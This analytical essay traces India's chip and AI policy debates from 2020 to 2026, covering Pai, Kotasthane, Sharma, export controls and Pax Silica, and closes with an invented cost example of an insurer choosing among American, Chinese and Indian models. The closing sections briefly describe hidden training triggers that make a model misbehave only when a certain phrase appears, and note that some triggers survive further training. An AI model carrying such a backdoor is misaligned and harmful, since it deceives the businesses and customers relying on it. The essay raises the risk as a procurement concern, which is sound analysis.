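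Pai drew three lessons for India in March 2024. He called public support for basic chip manufacturing "well-considered", because no country had built that capability without massive government help. He added that no country had built it "on the wrong side of the United States" either, and gave China before Xi as an example. He also wanted India to use East Asian supply chains more, quoting Kotasthane's prediction that dependence on East Asia would probably last another two decades.

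In 2021 Pai had preferred joint research and access to design tools over subsidies for self-sufficiency. By 2024 he was noticeably more favourable to subsidies, though the two positions are compatible, since a country can pay for some basic factories without trying to make everything itself. The Indian government had meanwhile launched a subsidy scheme worth 760 billion rupees, about $10 billion, in December 2021.

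The historical rule about the United States needs some qualification. The Soviet Union made its own chips throughout the Cold War, although it never caught up. SMIC has advanced through three generations of 7nm under American sanctions, but with machines and know-how acquired largely when relations with the United States were better. American goodwill looks nearly necessary for a newcomer that wants to compete, but it is plainly not sufficient, since many of America's friends have no chip industry.

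India's plants follow the modest course that Pai recommended. The government is targeting processes between 28 and 90 nanometres, which serve carmakers, telecoms and industrial automation. The largest project is a factory in Gujarat that Tata Electronics is building with the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC for $11 billion, according to Fortune. It is the clearest example of India drawing on East Asia, as Pai advised. *Taiwan-India Chips Cooperation and the Logic of Choosing India* (Bhandari, 2024) also identifies Taiwan's expertise as especially valuable to India. The American company Micron is spending $2.75 billion on a plant in the same state to package and test chips, an easier business to enter than making them.

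Progress has been slow compared with the government's ambitions. India wants to meet 75 per cent of its own demand for chips by 2030, but in May 2026 it still imported nine out of ten chips, according to The Week's *The 'Techade' begins* (2026). Too few Indian engineers knew how to manufacture chips, so companies had to train a workforce from scratch. When Tata's factory was taking shape, Singal warned in *Breaking The Silicon Ceiling* (2025) that a chip industry needs far more than capital. Even a full set of working plants at 28 nanometres and above could not make the advanced processors in Indian phones and data centres, so the 75 per cent target looks out of reach.

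*Future of India Semiconductor Industry* (2026), a ten-year plan from the government's think tank, NITI Aayog, presents domestic chips as a means to strategic autonomy. NITI Aayog concedes that India "cannot do everything at once" and says it should concentrate on a few fields, such as design or advanced packaging.

Rakesh Kumar, a US-based professor who writes about Indian technology, has doubted India's chip manufacturing plans for years. In *India's foray into chip manufacturing is doomed* (2022), he urged India to concentrate on designing chips instead. In Business Today's *China is both a model and a warning for India's chip ambitions* (2026), he said that advanced manufacturing would be "particularly hard" for India in the medium term. Pai could agree with the later remark, since he recommended only basic manufacturing. They still disagree about whether basic factories are worth the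 subsidy.

Pai's forecast partly supports Kumar's argument. If Chinese and Western suppliers continue to mix in the middle and lower parts of the market, India's factories will compete there with Chinese ones. SMIC's recent growth came partly from controller and power-management chips, which older processes make well. American controls do little to protect a new Indian plant from that competition. The better argument for the subsidy is that a domestic factory could keep carmakers and telecoms firms running if China stopped selling chips.

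Good relations between India and the United States have not removed the obstacles to semiconductor cooperation. *The Unresolved Challenges in U.S.–India Semiconductor Cooperation* (Mittal, 2026) found that the American export control bureau is short of resources and seems slower to approve routine licences for partners such as India. Indian regulators also cause delays. American companies want to know how much India will pay in its next round of subsidies, which the government had not settled by May 2026. They also have more to gain from advanced chips than from the older kinds India plans to make. Some Americans fear that India will become a second China, absorbing foreign technology and then competing with its suppliers. Mittal thinks India's record gives no grounds for this suspicion, but recommends clear rules on shared intellectual property and on who ends up using the technology.

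### How far to trust the West

Two weeks after telling India to stay on good terms with the United States, Pai published a much harsher column about the West in Mint, *Why should the rest of the world trust the West* (2024). He accuses Western countries of abandoning free trade and the rules they once promoted. He says the United States "asphyxiated" the World Trade Organization, and he fears that the West will break its climate promises after poorer countries have made expensive investments based on them. He criticises the economist Angus Deaton for arguing that people owe more to their fellow citizens than to foreigners. He concludes that it is "no longer tenable to take any deal or norm at face value".

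The column is about trade, immigration and climate, and doesn't mention chips. But a government that puts its own citizens first in trade may well do the same with processors and design software, and India could then rely on a promise of access only while Washington had an interest in keeping it. Pai's advice on chips still holds, because it depends on American power rather than American promises. His bubbles of trust are more vulnerable, because an Indian company that builds its products around a partner's technology has to believe that the partner will still be selling it in ten years.

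## 2025 and 2026: open AI models and doubts about American supply

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips India could buy, even though the United States was India's preferred partner. Pai wanted to keep China at a distance, but that same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful AI model that anyone could download. Over the next two years Washington changed its chip policy several times, and Indian writers argued about how far India should rely on the United States.

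### Pai's column on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, so users can run it on their own machines instead of paying to send questions to a closed model on its maker's servers. In *DeepSeek, AI sovereignty, and India* (2025), an Indian technologist who tried R1 within days of its release called it excellent at writing code. DeepSeek claimed to have built R1 for a fraction of the usual cost.

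Pai responded in *Mint* on 10 February with *India can play a role in shaping how AI diffuses through society* (2025). He wrote that DeepSeek had exposed the American industry's claims of supremacy as extravagant and "thrown the field wide open". In his view, anyone with above-average computer skills could now hope to run a model close to the best. He therefore expected the profits from AI to shift from building models to using them, and much earlier than people had thought. He compared AI to electricity, which changed every industry, and argued that early adopters could stay ahead for a long time. He wrote that India should think about how it adopts AI "as much as how India builds it".

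Open models have remained nearly as good as the best models, as Pai expected, but he made running them sound easier than it is. Serving a large model to thousands of customers takes many advanced processors, which India imports. DeepSeek needed such chips too. The Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* reports that a US congressional committee accused DeepSeek of training on Nvidia chips that the US government had restricted.

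Pai's advice to concentrate on adoption has held up well. Rhodium Group's October 2026 study *Hyperscaler Heaven?* found that India was building AI computing capacity faster than it could use it. Much of that capacity stood idle even at subsidised prices. India therefore needs more companies with a use for AI before it needs more chips.

The brief Pai co-wrote in January 2026 still recommended looking to the West for capital and technology, so his enthusiasm for DeepSeek does not mean he had changed his mind about the United States.

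### The AI Diffusion Framework

The AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 rule, sorted countries by how far Washington trusted them. The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced AI chips without limit, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy none. India was in the middle tier, whose purchases were capped. *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (Kotasthane 2026) puts India's cap at the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 processors from 2025 to 2027.

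The Takshashila Institution pointed out that the cap itself was far above Indian demand and would have done little immediate harm. In its paper, the institution was more concerned about investment. Many multinationals run engineering centres in India, and a company unsure of getting chips there might move its most advanced work to a country in the top tier.

The ranking was more awkward for Pai than the cap, because Washington had in effect drawn up its own bubble of trust and left India out. The top tier included the United States, Japan, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea, five of the six partners he had named in 2020. Singapore, the sixth, was in the middle tier with India.

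The Trump administration repealed the rule in May 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The diplomatic reason gives Pai's case some support, since it suggests that Washington wants to avoid offending its partners. But a company building a data centre has to plan several years ahead, and this rule lasted four months. When Kotasthane wrote in April 2026, Washington had still not settled on a replacement.

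India remained subject to American export rules after the repeal. The Commerce Department also warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips without permission could bring criminal penalties. American lawmakers proposed a Chip Security Act that would require advanced chips to report their location. The Takshashila paper objected that such tracking would raise costs and intrude on friendly countries.

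### Trump's reversals on chips for China

Washington was just as changeable about selling chips to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of the H20, a processor that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. The ban cost Nvidia $5.5 billion in unsold stock. In July the administration allowed sales again, but Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying, citing fears of backdoors. In January 2026 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200 if the US government received a 25 per cent surcharge.

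This is hard to reconcile with Pai's claim that the United States is determined to contain China. A government trying to contain a rival would not normally let it buy better processors in return for a share of the price. Pai could answer that the most important controls remained, because China still could not buy the machines that make the most advanced chips. Trump may also have been forced to retreat. In *Heads you win, tails I lose*, an essay for the magazine India's World, Lokendra Sharma, another Takshashila researcher, cites a suggestion by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman that China's restrictions on rare earths prompted the change. If they are right, Washington still wanted to contain China but could no longer do so as fully.

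### Pax Silica and the Quad

In February 2025 Narendra Modi and Trump launched the TRUST technology initiative, which named semiconductors as a core area of cooperation, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Relations then worsened over tariffs and other disputes. Trump also threatened Apple with tariffs for moving iPhone production to India, the kind of investment that closer ties were supposed to bring.

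When the United States launched the Pax Silica coalition, it left India out. In January 2026 the American envoy invited India to join, and India signed on 20 February, the last day of an AI summit in New Delhi. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, had expected India to join eventually but not so soon. India also signed a separate AI partnership with the United States that month. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, called the two agreements an important turning point.

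Pax Silica covers minerals, energy, chips, data centres, AI models and transport. Kotasthane explained the idea in an interview with the US Embassy's magazine in New Delhi, which the Takshashila Institution republished as *Investigating the Potential of Pax Silica*. Members would let goods, designs and data move fairly freely among themselves. Each would specialise in part of the supply chain, with enough duplication that losing one supplier would not stop the rest. This is close to Pai's 2020 proposal, except that Washington started with a group of countries instead of pairs.

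Kotasthane had doubts about how it would work in practice. He found the American fact sheet full of vague announcements and short on workable policy. Taiwan, the most important manufacturer, was missing. Above all, membership does not guarantee India a set number of chips at a set price. According to a Pacific Forum brief, India's greatest risk was joining on unequal terms, with the important decisions made elsewhere. These objections do not make joining a mistake, since India would have had even less say from outside. But the Diffusion Framework showed that India had no assurance of supply, and joining has not yet provided one.

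The Quad, which Pai had chosen in 2021 as the home for his bubbles, had weakened. The American National Security Strategy of late 2025 ranked it relatively low, according to Mint's editorial *US strategy* (2025), which advised India to pursue its interests on its own terms. Early in 2026 the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asked whether the Quad could regain momentum now that India and the United States had patched up their quarrel. By then Pax Silica looked more likely to provide the technology framework Pai had wanted, and it depends much more on the United States than the Quad does.

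### Kotasthane on selling chips to China

In an April 2026 brief, Kotasthane considers from India's point of view whether the United States should sell advanced AI processors to China. American policy assumes that denying China chips denies it computing power, and that China cannot build capable AI without that power. Kotasthane thinks the second assumption was wrong, because Chinese companies made up for weaker chips with cheap energy, better algorithms and a large engineering workforce. He still sees some sense in restricting the most advanced chipmaking machines, but little in restricting the chips themselves.

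He estimates that the controls perhaps gained the United States two or three years in the most advanced chipmaking, while Pai estimated at least five. Their views on AI are closer, since Pai also thought better algorithms could help China.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, describes AI as a five-layer cake, and Kotasthane assesses India layer by layer. India is strongest in the top layer, applications, because its IT companies have spent three decades fitting other people's technology into businesses. It has early models of its own. Its engineers design chips for foreign companies, which own most of the designs. It is short of electricity, and its data centres have a capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of America's or China's. He calls India a "consumer-integrator", a country that buys chips and models from others and makes money by applying them.

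Kotasthane wants both China and the United States to have strong AI industries, because a consumer does best when suppliers compete. He describes two feedback loops. When Chinese developers buy American chips, the revenue pays for research, which produces better chips and more sales. When Washington blocks those sales, the developers put more effort into Chinese chips, and each success encourages further effort while taking business from American firms. India gets open Chinese models either way, because a model trained on Chinese hardware will also run on American hardware. But if American chip companies lose business, he argues, India's main supplier will have less reason to offer it reliable terms.

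That last step is doubtful, because a chipmaker that has lost its Chinese customers has more reason to please its Indian ones. India's trouble in 2025 came from the American government's Diffusion Framework, which Nvidia had publicly attacked. Kotasthane himself says the drive for Chinese chips now sustains itself. If so, renewed American sales would do little to restore the old arrangement. His broader point that India benefits from having several suppliers does not depend on the loops.

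He gives India four main pieces of advice:

- Spread AI through Indian industry and public services, where the country has most to gain.
- Use Pax Silica to negotiate guaranteed access to computing power and models.
- Pay for open software that lets programs run on any company's chips. Most Indian AI engineers work with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes switching to another chipmaker expensive.
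- Use American, Chinese and Indian models for different purposes.

Kotasthane also wants India to refuse to join any coalition that would restrict the release of open models. He would keep Chinese hardware out of all of India's AI systems, and Chinese models out of defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure.

Kotasthane's first recommendation matches Pai's February 2025 column, and his exclusion of Chinese hardware fits Pai's older advice to stay out of the Sinosphere. They differ on Chinese models. In 2021 Pai wanted the Quad to contain the Sinosphere in cyberspace, while Kotasthane calls DeepSeek an "input" for India and wants more models like it. But Pai has also welcomed DeepSeek, which narrows the difference. A company that has downloaded a model also depends on China much less than one that uses a Chinese phone network, because the Chinese developer cannot switch off the company's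 copy.

### Sharma on rivalry and rapprochement

Sharma wrote his essay after Trump and Xi reached a deal in Busan, South Korea, in late 2025. He argues that India loses when the United States and China compete, because each restricts exports and the restrictions hit other countries too. The Diffusion Framework and China's rare earth controls both had this effect. He thinks India also loses when the two countries reconcile, because Washington then needs China's neighbours less and companies have less reason to move factories from China to India.

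He says India could escape this by joining one side completely, but that would not serve its long-term interests. He wants India to support open technology, which is harder for any government to cut off, and suggests developing an alternative to CUDA with Europe. He also urges India to work with foreign partners while they are still willing. India survived later bans on nuclear and space technology partly because it had already learned from Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States. He also wants India to put great effort into spreading AI through its economy. He draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that Britain and then the United States rose by spreading new technologies across many industries better than their rivals did.

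Sharma and Pai both favour spreading AI and think it foolish to try to make everything at home. They differ on how much to rely on Washington. In 2020 Pai assumed that American hostility to China would last and would make India valuable. Sharma points out that India's value can fall when American policy changes, and events in 2025 support him. But the history Sharma cites also supports Pai's recommendation to take as much as possible from American partners while they are offering it.

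"Neither rivalry nor rapprochement" slightly overstates its case. American companies first moved production from China to India because of the rivalry, and Washington invited India into Pax Silica while competing with Beijing. India probably does best when the two powers are wary of each other but still trading.

### Partnership, hedging or self-reliance

In 2026 the debate in India was partly about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find serious flaws in software. In April Anthropic delayed the model's public release while American companies fixed their systems. Indian banks and ministries run much of the same software. In its paper on the Diffusion Framework, Takshashila had foreseen a world in which a few countries had the most powerful systems and the rest used weaker open ones.

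Arun (2026), in *The Mythos Factor*, concluded that India must build its own frontier model. According to Gateway House, a Mumbai think tank, the talk in New Delhi had moved to "digital swaraj", or technological self-rule. *The Pioneer*, an Indian newspaper, similarly argued in *The silicon shackle* that India could end up supplying apps and data while foreign export licences set the pace of its growth.

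Kotasthane was less alarmed. He expected other companies to match Mythos soon and concluded that India should get better at repairing its own software. That is sensible, but even a few months' wait for a comparable model matters to a bank whose systems have unrepaired flaws. The stronger objection to self-reliance is that a frontier model built in India would still be trained on imported chips. *The Pioneer* itself noted that single American companies already run clusters five times the size of India's national target. Pai called technological sovereignty self-defeating in 2021, and these figures are consistent with his view.

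By contrast, Bajraktari and Jaishankar (2026), in *A US-India Partnership for the AI Age*, argue that the United States needs Indian talent and data to stay ahead of China. If they are right, India can ask for something in return. About a fifth of the world's chip design engineers work in India, and Kotasthane considers talent the country's quickest route to influence. But most of these engineers work for American companies, so India could not withhold their labour without hurting the engineers themselves.

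Most accounts of India's actual conduct describe hedging. Vaishnav, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) find in *India and a Changing Global Order* that Trump's second term unsettled India but did not end its hedging, and that the United States remains central to its long-term aims. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) compares India with the United Arab Emirates and concludes that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on Washington or Beijing.

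India can hedge more with AI models than with chips and cloud computing. It can use models from several countries at once and switch between them easily. For chips and cloud computing, it relies on American companies and has ruled out the main Chinese alternative. Rhodium therefore describes India as central to American plans for exporting AI, despite India's talk of non-alignment. Pai's case for partnership is strongest for hardware because India has few other options there.

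### An illustration: one company and three models

This example and its figures are invented. An insurance company in Pune receives a million customer questions a month and wants an AI model to answer them. Staff handle any question the model cannot, at 50 rupees each. The calculation leaves out software fees and servers.

| Model | Questions answered | Staff cost per year | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
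| American closed model | 90% | 60 million rupees | The maker or Washington withdraws access |
| Chinese open-weight model | 86% | 84 million rupees | Hidden behaviour left over from training |
| Indian open-weight model | 82% | 108 million rupees | The model falls behind its rivals |

The American model is cheapest as long as it stays available. If the company lost access for a month and had no replacement, staff would have to answer every question that month, and the year's bill would rise to 105 million rupees. Even so, the American model would be cheaper on average than the Chinese one unless the yearly chance of such a loss was above about 53 per cent.

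If the company kept the Chinese model ready as a backup, the same lost month would bring the year's bill to 62 million rupees, 43 million less than without it. With a one in ten chance of losing access each year, the backup would be worth having if it cost less than 4.3 million rupees a year. This is the commercial case for Kotasthane's advice to use several models.

The company can train the Chinese model further on its own examples to correct many of its faults, such as political censorship. But nobody can fully check what went into the original training, which might have taught the model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears. Researchers have found that some hidden triggers of this kind survive later training.

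The Indian option could be Sarvam 105B, which Sarvam AI released in March 2026. Sarvam trained it from scratch in India on the country's ten most widely spoken languages, so it might do better than assumed in the table if most customers write in Marathi or Tamil. The insurer would still depend on imported processors if it ran either open model on its own servers.

The insurer could reasonably choose the American model to answer questions about policies and keep the Chinese one in reserve. If it later let the assistant approve payments, a hidden trigger in the Chinese model could cost it far more than a few wrong answers would. Using the Indian model as the backup instead would add only 2 million rupees to the cost of a month without the American model.
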